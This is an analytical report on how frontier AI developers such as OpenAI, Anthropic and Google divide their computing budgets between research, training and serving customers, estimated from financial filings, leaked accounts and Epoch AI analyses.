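# How frontier AI developers divide their compute among experiments, training and customers

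## What an AI developer's compute is used for and how shares are measured

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The largest are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Each owns or rents specialised chips, whose computing capacity the industry calls compute. Developers divide this compute among experiments, training new models and running finished models for customers, and they rarely disclose how much goes to each. So far the split has mattered mainly to investors and competitors. It would matter far more if AI systems came to do AI research themselves, which the industry openly aims to achieve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises the core business plan in Anthropic's share-listing documents as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI. An automated researcher, an AI system that chooses,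 runs and interprets experiments with little human help, needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. Serving paying customers requires those chips too, so the pace of automated research would depend partly on how developers divide them.

### The uses

Work on a new model starts with small experiments. A researcher changes one thing, such as the mix of training text or the design of the network, trains small models with and without the change, and compares them. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so developers test it in larger trial runs before they commit a big cluster of chips for months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, notes that people in the field often call these trial runs "derisking runs". Experiment compute is the compute used for both the small experiments and the trial runs.

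The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. After every batch of text, the chips adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Some developers add mid-training on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The final training run comprises both the pre-training and the post-training of a model that the developer releases. When a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, Denain and Wu (2026), in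 *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count the compute for the base model only once.

Besides these runs, developers use chips in ways that outsiders easily overlook. They create synthetic data by having existing models write text, solve problems or filter documents, and they train later models on the results. They also use chips for evaluation, which means testing models' abilities and safety, both during experiments and before a release. Inference means running a model to get output from it, and internal inference means doing so for the developer's own staff, mainly with coding and research agents. Research compute is the compute used for experiments, synthetic data, final training runs, evaluation and the AI systems that researchers use.

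The remaining compute goes to customer inference, which means running finished models for people outside the company. Some people pay for a subscription, and some businesses pay by the token through a programming interface (API). Many others use a chatbot for free. The chips do the same work for paying and free users, but free users bring in no subscription revenue, so their share of the compute is hard to find in the accounts.

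In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that developers track their compute in nearly these same categories. They expect companies to have the raw numbers already, because developers need them to manage costs and plan infrastructure. They think the main difficulty is deciding which category each workload belongs in.

### Cases on the boundary

The difficulty arises largely because people tend to merge two ways of dividing compute, by kind of computation and by purpose. The first separates training, which changes a model's parameters, from inference, which produces output without changing them. The second separates research from serving customers. Generating synthetic data, evaluating models and running a researcher's coding agent are all inference done for research. A statement that a company uses half its compute for inference could therefore mean that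 half goes to running models for any purpose, or that half goes to serving customers.

The two divisions differ most for reinforcement learning. To learn from a task, the model first has to attempt it, often many times and at great length, and the chips then spend comparatively little time adjusting its parameters. Denain and Wu call the process "inference-heavy". For most of a run, the chips do much the same work as they would for a customer. The run is still research compute because the output goes to a grader and the purpose is to improve the model, though someone who watched only the hardware might well classify the whole run as inference. The compute belongs to the final training run if the developer releases the resulting model.

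Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent to write and launch an experiment that trains a small model. The chips that run the agent are doing internal inference, while the chips that train the model are doing an experiment. Both are research compute, but only the training is experiment compute, and a developer that wants to know how much its automated researchers cost has to track the two separately. The agent may run on the same servers as the public product, where its requests look like a customer's unless somebody labels them. The company's lawyers or salespeople may also use the agent, and their use is internal inference but not research.

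Chats with free users raise a different problem, because the computation that answers a user may also produce data that the developer trains on months later. It is cleaner to classify compute by what the developer ran the chips for at the time, so the answer is customer inference and the later training is research. If the answer counted partly as research because it helped collect data, part of all customer inference would count as research too, since paying customers also reveal what a model does badly.

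The rule works less well for a large run with disappointing results. If a developer trains a large model and then decides not to release it, the run doesn't count as a final training run, even though nobody could have told it from one when it started. Denain and Wu count the training of unreleased models as exploration, together with experiments, so their division between experiments and final runs depends partly on a decision the company makes after the compute has been used.

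### Dollars, chip-hours and operations

Once the uses have names, a share still needs a unit, and the published figures come in three. Dollars measure what the developer pays. Chip-hours measure how long it occupies the hardware: a thousand chips running for a day make 24,000 chip-hours. Operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), measure the arithmetic that the chips perform, each FLOP being one addition or multiplication. The formula that Denain and Wu use to get from operations to dollars links all three:

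cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that a workload achieves. Multiplying the two gives the chip's actual operations per second, and multiplying that by 3,600 gives operations per hour. Dividing the workload's total FLOP by this hourly figure gives chip-hours, and multiplying chip-hours by the price per chip-hour gives the cost in dollars.

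Utilisation makes a share of dollars differ from a share of operations. If a training run and a batch of experiments each cost $100 million on the same type of chip, rented at $2 an hour, each gets 50 million chip-hours. In this example, the training run achieves 30% utilisation and the experiments 10%, and the chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the figure that Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's H800.

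| | Training run | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chip-hours at $2 | 50 million | 50 million |
| Utilisation | 30% | 10% |
| Operations | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Share of dollars | 50% | 50% |
| Share of operations | 75% | 25% |

Price and peak speed cancel out when a share of spending is converted into a share of operations, so the conversion depends only on the ratio of the two utilisations. A given ratio has a larger relative effect on a small share than on a large one. If a final training run accounts for a tenth of research spending and has three times the utilisation of the other research, it performs a quarter of the research operations.

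A gap like this is realistic, though nobody outside the companies knows its size. Experiments waste time when chips sit idle between jobs, jobs crash, or researchers stop to debug, whereas engineers work to keep the hardware busy during a long final run. Denain and Wu note this difference as a caveat to their estimates, which are in dollars.

Inference has lower utilisation than training because a model writes one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, so its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. In pre-training, the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once. Serving many users together narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10%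 in the appendix. The geometric midpoints of those two ranges differ by about a factor of three, and so does the estimated cost of a given amount of reinforcement learning.

Cost estimates are very uncertain even for pre-training. Denain and Wu assume a price between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $12 million at 35% utilisation and the low price, and about $56 million at 15% utilisation and the high price. Outsiders can sometimes avoid assuming a utilisation rate by estimating chip-hours directly. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied an estimate of the cluster's size by the length of the run and the rental price, because it had better evidence on those than on the number of operations.

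Chip-hours are an imperfect measure because chips differ in speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on its rated speed for 8-bit operations. An Nvidia GB200 counts as about two and a half H100s, and an Amazon Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. An H100 is rated at roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a count of operations that doesn't state the precision is ambiguous by about a factor of two. To estimate the number of chips from a bill, Epoch AI divides the yearly rate of spending by the price per chip-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year. A company spending at a rate of $3.5 billion a year, at $2 per chip-hour, has about 200,000 H100 equivalents.

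Compute prices also differ between companies and over time. Google designs its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin, and Epoch AI suggests that its cost may be under $1 for an hour of H100-equivalent capacity. Two companies with the same research budget in dollars may therefore have very different amounts of research compute. The choice of unit can also change a comparison substantially. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, measured in electrical power, at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Possible reasons listed by Epoch AI include cheaper chips, growth late in the year and a difference in accounting.

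The best unit depends on the question. Operations suit comparisons with a model's published training compute, and dollars suit questions about budgets. Chip-hours are the most relevant unit for whether customers take compute away from experiments, because a chip serving customers for an hour is unavailable for experiments during that hour, however efficiently it would have run either. Most of the available records are in dollars, but if a company pays about the same price for all its chips, the shares are nearly equal in dollars and chip-hours, so dollar records can help answer this question too.

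### What the accounts show

Company accounts sort costs by purpose, which is helpful, but the categories are meant for investors. Research and development (R&D) includes compute for experiments and training, as well as researchers' salaries and data purchases. Cost of revenue is the cost of serving paying customers. Sales and marketing covers spending to win customers, and general and administrative covers the rest.

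Compute costs can appear in any of these four expense lines. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from audited accounts that OpenAI recorded payments to Microsoft, a major compute supplier, under all four. Those payments made up a little over half of the R&D line and about four-fifths of cost of revenue. They may not all be for compute, and OpenAI also buys compute elsewhere, so neither fraction is a compute share. But the fractions show that the R&D line can't be treated as research compute, or cost of revenue as customer inference, without a correction.

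Analysts often have to treat a company's cost of revenue as its spending on inference compute. If they know the company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after cost of revenue), they can calculate that cost. Epoch AI took a reported 40% gross margin for Anthropic in 2025, treated the other 60% of revenue as inference compute, and used reported spending on training as R&D compute. This method is reasonable but probably overestimates inference compute slightly, because serving customers also takes staff. In a separate analysis of whether AI companies can make a profit, Epoch AI counted both staff pay and compute as costs of running models.

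The largest gap in this scheme is how to classify the cost of serving free users. They generate no revenue, so it is unclear whether this is a cost of revenue. In an online discussion under a question from simonw, a commenter who runs an inference company wrote that free usage "usually goes in sales and marketing", as a customer acquisition cost. Another replied that a company might charge part of it to R&D if the usage data helped research. Forum comments are weak evidence of what frontier developers do, but analysts who study these companies do not agree either. Epoch AI combines paid and free users in its figure for inference compute. PitchBook (2026), a provider of investment research, includes OpenAI's free tier in gross margin, at an estimated $2.9 billion, and adds that no public disclosure captures it.

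At least one of OpenAI's internal financial measures excludes free users. Muppidi, in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*, described a "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. Fortune (2025), relaying that report, specified that the measure covers both corporate and consumer products. OpenAI could therefore have a high compute margin and still spend a very large amount on inference for paying and free users combined. The audited accounts do not make clear where OpenAI records the cost of serving free users. Zitron found $527 million of payments to Microsoft under sales and marketing in 2025, which could be for free users' compute, though the article does not identify their purpose. PitchBook's estimate of the cost of free users is more than five times as large. The two figures may refer to different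 periods, but if the estimate is roughly right, most of that cost is recorded on another line or was paid to another supplier.

How a company classifies its compute spending can change the measured research share even when the use of compute stays the same. For example, a hypothetical developer spends $10 billion on compute: $5 billion on research, $3 billion on paying customers and $2 billion on free users. Research's share is 50%. If the company records free usage under marketing, an analyst who doesn't know this and adds up only the compute under R&D and cost of revenue will get a research share of 62.5%. If the company instead records free usage under R&D because the chats are useful data, the share rises to 70%.

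Internal inference is hard to classify for the opposite reason, which is that it fits under several expense lines. By purpose, a researcher's coding agent belongs in R&D, an agent that helps customer support belongs in cost of revenue, and one that drafts sales letters belongs in marketing. If all of them run on the servers that answer customers, the company must choose a measure for dividing the bill, such as tokens or hours, and outsiders do not see which one it chose. None of the standard lines isolates internal inference. That is unfortunate, because Chan and colleagues argue that growth in internal inference relative to customer inference would be one sign that AI systems were taking over research.

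Some figures group costs by type instead of purpose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a total of this kind for the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) gives one of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. Such totals are good evidence of how fast a company is growing. Calculating a split from them requires a second figure, for research or for customers, that covers the same period and the same kinds of cost.

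Developers also differ in how they account for sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer other developers' models to their own cloud customers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic books all the revenue from such sales and pays for the compute, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. The same traffic would therefore have counted as customer inference in Anthropic's accounts but not in OpenAI's. Epoch AI follows each company's own treatment and estimates that this choice may change its estimates of their total compute by 10 to 25%. A developer may also have no control over the chips a cloud company uses to serve its models, in which case it could not switch them to research.

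### Timing

Accounts also differ in when they record the cost of compute. A developer that rents chips generally records the cost in the period in which it uses them. One that buys chips pays upfront but records the cost over the years it expects them to last. If it buys $10 billion of chips and spreads the cost evenly over five years, it records an expense of $2 billion in the first year, even though it has already paid the full price and is running all the chips.

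Companies can also spread the cost of rented compute over several years if they regard the research it was used for as having lasting value. The reports on which Epoch AI based its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending listed $1 billion of research compute "amortized over 'multiple years'", separately from $3 billion of training compute. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, so it doubled the $1 billion to estimate the full cost. Because it did not know how OpenAI distinguished research from training, it combined the two, for a total of $5 billion in research compute. If it had assumed three years, the total would have been $6 billion.

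When a developer uses both owned and rented chips, its published figures can leave out part of its research budget. Denain and Wu used stock-market listing documents to study two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax rents all the compute it uses for research, while Z.ai also owns some equipment. Z.ai's published figure for research compute covers only fees to outside suppliers, so it is somewhat too low, by an unknown amount.

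Finally, developers use compute on a model some months before they release it, and these companies grow so fast that a few months matter. A final training run that finished in December may produce a release in March, so comparing a calendar year's spending with the same year's releases would match that model to the wrong year's budget. Denain and Wu therefore match each period of spending to the models that the company released in a period starting one quarter later.

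## How OpenAI and Anthropic divide compute between research and customers

Outsiders can estimate the split between research and customers better for OpenAI and Anthropic than for the other largest developers, because journalists obtained financial documents from OpenAI and Anthropic published its accounts when it applied to list its shares in October 2026. OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on research in 2024 and roughly 45% to 60% in 2025. Anthropic spent about 60% on research in 2025. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and other uses that bring in no revenue. The documents behind these percentages count different things, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

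### OpenAI in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI gave investors a breakdown of its costs, which The Information and The New York Times reported. OpenAI put training compute for the year at $3 billion and inference compute at $1.8 billion. It listed another $1 billion for research compute, but this was only the part charged to 2024, because OpenAI spread the cost of that research over several years.

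Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled this part, which brings research compute, including training, to $5 billion. Inference stays at $1.8 billion, so research's share is 74%.

The two-year schedule is a guess, but research's share doesn't depend on it much. The share would be 69% ($4 billion of $5.8 billion) with no adjustment and 77% ($6 billion of $7.8 billion) with a three-year schedule. Doubling the $1 billion also assumes that all of it is for research done in 2024, but some could be the second instalment for research done in 2023. If OpenAI had spent $500 million on such research in 2023, $250 million of the $1 billion would be for that earlier work. The other $750 million would be half of what OpenAI spent on such research in 2024, so the full amount would be $1.5 billion and research's share would be 71%.

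A more serious weakness is that OpenAI prepared the documents before the year ended, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch AI checked the figures against other information. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and reportedly made a large loss, so it must have spent much more than $4 billion, which is consistent with spending around $6 billion on compute. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave about half of revenue as margin, which is plausible. These checks would catch a large error but not a moderate one. If inference had cost $500 million more than projected, research's share would have been 68%.

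The $1.8 billion presumably excludes Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models. Microsoft owned the data centres that OpenAI rented, and licensed the models for its Copilot assistant and its Azure cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks this inference was significant but may have cost less than OpenAI's own, because OpenAI's products reportedly earned more than Microsoft's equivalents. If the two had cost the same, research would have taken 58% of all the compute used on OpenAI's models. The 74% figure, which excludes Microsoft's use, is more useful here because OpenAI could not have run experiments on chips that Microsoft was using for Copilot. OpenAI owned hardly any chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it could direct.

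### OpenAI in 2025

Zitron published OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. The costs include $19.18 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for cost of revenue.

The R&D line is 72% of R&D and cost of revenue combined. This is close to the 74% for 2024, but it overstates research's share of compute, because a much larger share of R&D than of cost of revenue goes to things other than compute, such as researchers' pay.

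OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, allow a rough correction. OpenAI recorded about $10 billion of these payments as R&D and $6.1 billion as cost of revenue. If all of this money paid for compute, 62% of it went to research and 38% to serving customers.

Free users could account for most of the remaining disagreement with other estimates. If cost of revenue already includes the $2.9 billion that PitchBook estimated for serving them, the customers' share stays at 38%. That $2.9 billion could instead consist entirely of the $0.5 billion paid to Microsoft under sales and marketing and $2.4 billion within R&D. Customers would then account for $9 billion of $16.6 billion, or 54%, and research for 46%.

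Epoch AI estimates that inference used 40% to 50% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, which is within this range. Its estimates are therefore compatible with the audited accounts, even though the customer share calculated from the raw expense lines is only 28%.

The corrected figures understate research's share if OpenAI used the compute it bought from other suppliers mainly for training. They also understate it if some payments to Microsoft were for things other than chips and OpenAI recorded them mainly under cost of revenue. A range of 45% to 60% for research is about as precise as the evidence allows.

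OpenAI has not published accounts to replace the leaked ones. In June 2026, it filed confidentially for a share listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A confidential filing lets a company show its accounts to the regulator without publishing them until it is nearly ready to sell shares. Brookhart, Huang and Patel wrote in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (July 2026) that OpenAI had reportedly postponed the listing until 2027.

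### Anthropic in 2025

Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic on figures that The Information reported in December 2025. Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for the year was revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. Training accounted for $4.1 billion of those expenses, and the reported gross margin of 40% implies $2.7 billion for inference. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and all other expenses, which Epoch AI could not separate.

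On these figures, research accounted for 60% of Anthropic's compute spending. Epoch AI took the $4.1 billion reported for "training" to be all of Anthropic's research compute. If The Information's source meant only the training of large models, the $2.9 billion includes some spending on experiments, and research's share was above 60%. Epoch AI describes its Anthropic estimates as "somewhat speculative", because second-hand reports rarely explain the accounting behind a number.

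Anthropic's own accounts later made it possible to check Epoch AI's estimate that the company spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months at $4.381 billion. For the fourth quarter, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives the ratio of revenue to compute cost as 0.67 in one place and 0.69 in another. Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of the year and $1.38 billion in the third quarter. If revenue for the full year was $4.5 billion, as projected, then fourth-quarter revenue was just under $2 billion and compute for that quarter cost about $2.9 billion. That brings the year's compute cost to about $7.3 billion, roughly half a billion more than Epoch AI's estimate. Compute for free users and for the staff's own use of Claude could explain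 the gap, since neither belongs in a training budget or necessarily in cost of revenue.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company must make before selling shares to the American public, became public on 26 October 2026. It includes accounts up to the end of June. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Anthropic manages and assesses its compute as a single pool, so the split between research and customers has to be calculated.

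Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, used the financial statements to calculate an upper limit on the share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving paying customers. The limit was 38% in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and then at least 73%, went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

The limit is consistent with a simple calculation from the gross margin:

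paying customers' share ≤ (1 − gross margin) × revenue ÷ compute spending

The product of the first two terms on the right is cost of revenue. If Anthropic records all compute for paying customers under cost of revenue, that compute cannot exceed the total, and it is probably somewhat lower because the total also includes staff costs. Dividing cost of revenue by total compute spending therefore gives a maximum for the customer share. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts Anthropic's margin at 85%. If this is the gross margin for the first half of 2026, cost of revenue was 15% of $16.286 billion in revenue, or $2.4 billion, which is 27% of the $8.945 billion spent on compute. For 2025, a 40% margin on $4.5 billion of revenue and a compute bill of $7.3 billion give 37%, one percentage point below Gan's figure. The limit from the registration statement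 and Epoch AI's earlier estimate are therefore nearly the same measurement, though the first is based on published accounts and the second on leaks.

The 73% is a minimum for everything except paying customers, not for research alone, because free users and staff outside research use an unknown part of it. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, concluded that R&D accounted for most of the $8.9 billion, which is probably right. Research would have received less than half of all compute only if free users and non-research staff had used at least 23% of it, or $2.1 billion in six months. That is nearly as much as the maximum of $2.4 billion for all paying customers.

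The maximum share of Anthropic's compute for paying customers fell from 38% to 27% because cost of revenue fell from about 60 cents per dollar of sales to 15 cents. This more than offset the rise in revenue per dollar of compute spending, from about $0.62 in 2025 to $1.82 in the first half of 2026. With an unchanged margin, that rise would have almost tripled the maximum share.

| Anthropic | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
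|---|---|---|
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.62 | $1.82 |
| Cost of revenue per dollar of revenue | about $0.60 | about $0.15 |
| Maximum share for paying customers | 38% | 27% |

Anthropic could make this change without taking chips away from paying customers. It spent at most about $2.8 billion on compute for them in all of 2025, and then at most $2.4 billion in half a year, which raised the upper limit by about 75% at a yearly rate. Spending on everything else nearly tripled, from about $4.5 billion to $13 billion a year. The cost of serving each dollar of sales fell, possibly because Anthropic ran its models more efficiently, sold more expensive products, or changed which costs it assigns to cost of revenue.

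### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic added unaudited results for July to September to its registration statement in the first amendment, on 2 November 2026. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reported that revenue rose to $16.956 billion, from $11.555 billion in the second quarter. According to Sacra, compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion, more than in the whole first half. That was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added a price range for the shares on 17 November.

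If cost of revenue was still 15% of revenue in the third quarter, paying customers used at most 26% of compute spending. But that 15% probably changed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts together took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Serving the same tokens at a lower price still takes the same chips, so price cuts raise the cost of serving each dollar of sales.

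Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half of the quarter's total, under short-term commitments. It says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. It attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to this expense and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

When a developer pays such different prices for its chips, customers' share of its compute spending can differ widely from their share of chip-hours. Suppose, for illustration, that short-term compute cost twice as much per chip-hour. The $5.0 billion would then have bought as many chip-hours as $2.5 billion under the multi-year contracts, and the whole $9.863 billion as many as about $7.4 billion. Paying customers who accounted for 26% of the dollars would have had 35% of the chip-hours if Anthropic served them entirely on the cheaper chips, or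 17% if it used only the more expensive ones. Neither extreme is likely, because Anthropic moves work around within one pool. Even so, a precise share of dollars for this quarter would leave the share of chips uncertain.

### Growth in total spending

Both companies' compute budgets are growing so quickly that either research or customer use can get a smaller share and still receive far more compute than before. Epoch AI researcher You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Gan reports from the registration statement that quarterly spending quadrupled within a year, reaching $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

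OpenAI started from a higher level, spending about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* puts its 2026 commitments at about $50 billion, a little under a threefold increase each year. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI in compute in 2025. Anthropic had closed much of the gap in spending by the third quarter of 2026, but it gained less in chips because its short-term compute is expensive.

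Research's share of OpenAI's compute spending fell from 74% in 2024 to between 46% and 62% in 2025, based on figures from Microsoft payments. Spending on research compute still grew, from $5 billion to between $7.6 billion and $10 billion.

Anthropic has committed to much more growth. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion after the third quarter, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. Tully counted $630 billion in seven large contracts in the original filing, about 70% of it non-cancellable, which Anthropic will have to pay whether or not customers want the capacity. If sales fall short, Anthropic could use chips it had intended for customers for research instead, provided it can still afford to run them.

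### Whether the two companies moved in opposite directions

Taken at face value, the estimates show OpenAI shifting compute towards customers and Anthropic shifting it towards research.

| Company and period | Source of the figures | Research | Customers | Research share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Epoch AI, from investor documents | $5bn | $1.8bn | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Audited expense lines, including staff | $19.18bn | $7.5bn | Unknown (72% of the two lines) |
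| OpenAI, 2025 | Calculation from payments to Microsoft | $7.6–10bn | $6.1–9bn | 46–62% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Epoch AI | No dollar figure | 40–50% | 50–60% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Epoch AI, from press reports | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Gan, from the registration statement | Part of the remainder | At most 38% (paying only) | Unknown (at least 62% outside paying customers) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Gan, from the registration statement; total of $8.945bn | Part of the remainder | At most 27% (paying only) | Unknown (at least 73% outside paying customers) |
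| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | First amendment; total of $9.863bn | No split | No split | Unknown |

However, OpenAI's fall came between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's rise came between 2025 and the first half of 2026. The only year with figures for both companies is 2025, when their splits were similar. Based on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, 62% of its compute was outside cost of revenue, if compute for free users is left out of the customers' share, as it may be for Anthropic. Counting all of OpenAI's cost of revenue as compute, as the calculation for Anthropic does, lowers this to 57%. Anthropic's figure is at least 62%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in either company's numbers.

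The fall in research's share of OpenAI's compute was probably real. For research to have kept 74% of compute in 2025, with $6.1 billion going to customers, OpenAI would have had to spend about $17 billion on research compute. That is almost nine-tenths of its R&D spending and would leave little more than $2 billion for researchers' salaries and shares, data and everything else. A change in how free users are counted cannot explain the whole fall. Even if the $1.8 billion for customers in 2024 excludes free users, customers' share still rose from 26% to 38% when free users are excluded from both years. The size of the fall is much less certain, because the 2024 share depends partly on projections and the 2025 share on an incomplete list of suppliers.

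Both figures for Anthropic's rise come from the same set of accounts, which makes them easier to compare, but they measure all the compute not used for paying customers, and research is only part of that. In 2025, the reported $4.1 billion for training was about 56% of the $7.3 billion bill, and free users and other internal use made up about 6%. If research's share had stayed at 56% in the first half of 2026, those other uses would have had to grow to at least 17% of the bill, or $1.5 billion in six months, about seven times their 2025 rate of spending. Wider use of coding agents by Anthropic's own staff could explain some growth in these uses, but an increase in research's share more likely explains most of the change.

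The figures support a fall in OpenAI's research share in 2025 and a probable rise in Anthropic's in early 2026. No comparable figures exist for OpenAI in 2026, so its share may have risen again that year. The figures therefore do not establish that the two companies chose different strategies over the same period.

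## What is known about Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers

Outsiders know less about how the AI labs at Google, Meta and SpaceX use compute than about how OpenAI and Anthropic do. All three companies publish financial accounts, but they also run other large businesses on the same kinds of chips. Google uses its chips to train and run its Gemini models, but also to rank search results and advertisements, recommend videos and rent capacity to Google Cloud customers. Meta uses much of its compute to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. SpaceX reports its AI lab, formerly called xAI, in the same accounting segment as the social network X.

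To calculate a research share for Google, Meta or SpaceX, an outsider needs to know how much of the company's compute its AI lab uses and how much of the lab's compute goes to research. The companies have disclosed a little about the lab's use and almost nothing about research. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, gave figures for both research and customers in their stock market listing documents.

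### Google

Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026 that "just over half of our ML [machine-learning] compute" would go to Google Cloud in 2026. The share for 2025 was around half, according to Epoch AI.

Alphabet has not explained whether this share measures electrical power, dollars or operations. Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* describes a keynote in which chief executive Sundar Pichai said that half of capital expenditure was going to Cloud. A share of capital expenditure differs from a share of compute, because capital expenditure is one year's spending on buildings and equipment, while compute includes chips from earlier years. Only about 60% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure goes to servers, and the rest goes to data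 centres and networking equipment.

The division also differs from the one between research and customers. The Cloud half includes businesses' use of Gemini and the chips that Google rents to other companies, such as Anthropic. The other half includes experiments and training at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, along with the consumer Gemini chatbot, AI answers in search, and advertising. DeepMind's experiments and training can therefore use at most about half of Google's ML compute, and probably use much less.

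Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's total use, including inference for customers, by assigning it a share of each half:

DeepMind's share = 50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46%

The 35% is DeepMind's share of the Cloud half. Epoch AI thinks that Google sells less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI does, and that Anthropic used under a million H100 equivalents for all its inference at the end of 2025. Business use of Gemini therefore probably took less than half of Cloud's 1.6 to 2 million. The 57% is DeepMind's share of the other half, and Epoch AI has little direct evidence for it. Epoch AI says the whole estimate involves "significant guesswork" and considers anything from a third to two-thirds plausible.

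Epoch AI has made similar estimates for Meta and SpaceX. All of them combine research with customer inference.

| Lab, end of 2025 | Parent's working chips (H100 equivalents) | Lab's share of them | Lab's compute, including rented chips | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3.4 million | 46% | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.7 million | 52% | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
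| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | 100% | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.8 million |

Google owned far more chips than OpenAI used, but DeepMind may have had less compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute at 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

The best clue to DeepMind's research compute is an Alphabet expense line called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.76 billion in 2025. It consists mainly of shared AI research and development, but also covers philanthropy and some legal and personnel costs. OpenAI's R&D line was only slightly larger, at $19.18 billion, and Google pays much less for an hour of computing. Epoch AI infers that DeepMind used roughly a million H100 equivalents for research at the end of 2025. That would be 63% of DeepMind's estimated compute, but the total is so uncertain that this percentage is nearly useless. The same million would be 99% of the total at the bottom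 of its 90% interval and 39% at the top.

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that about 40% of all Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. As Epoch AI points out, this is hard to reconcile with how Alphabet says it divides its compute. If Cloud took half and DeepMind's training took 40%, only 10% would remain for the consumer chatbot, search, advertising and video recommendations.

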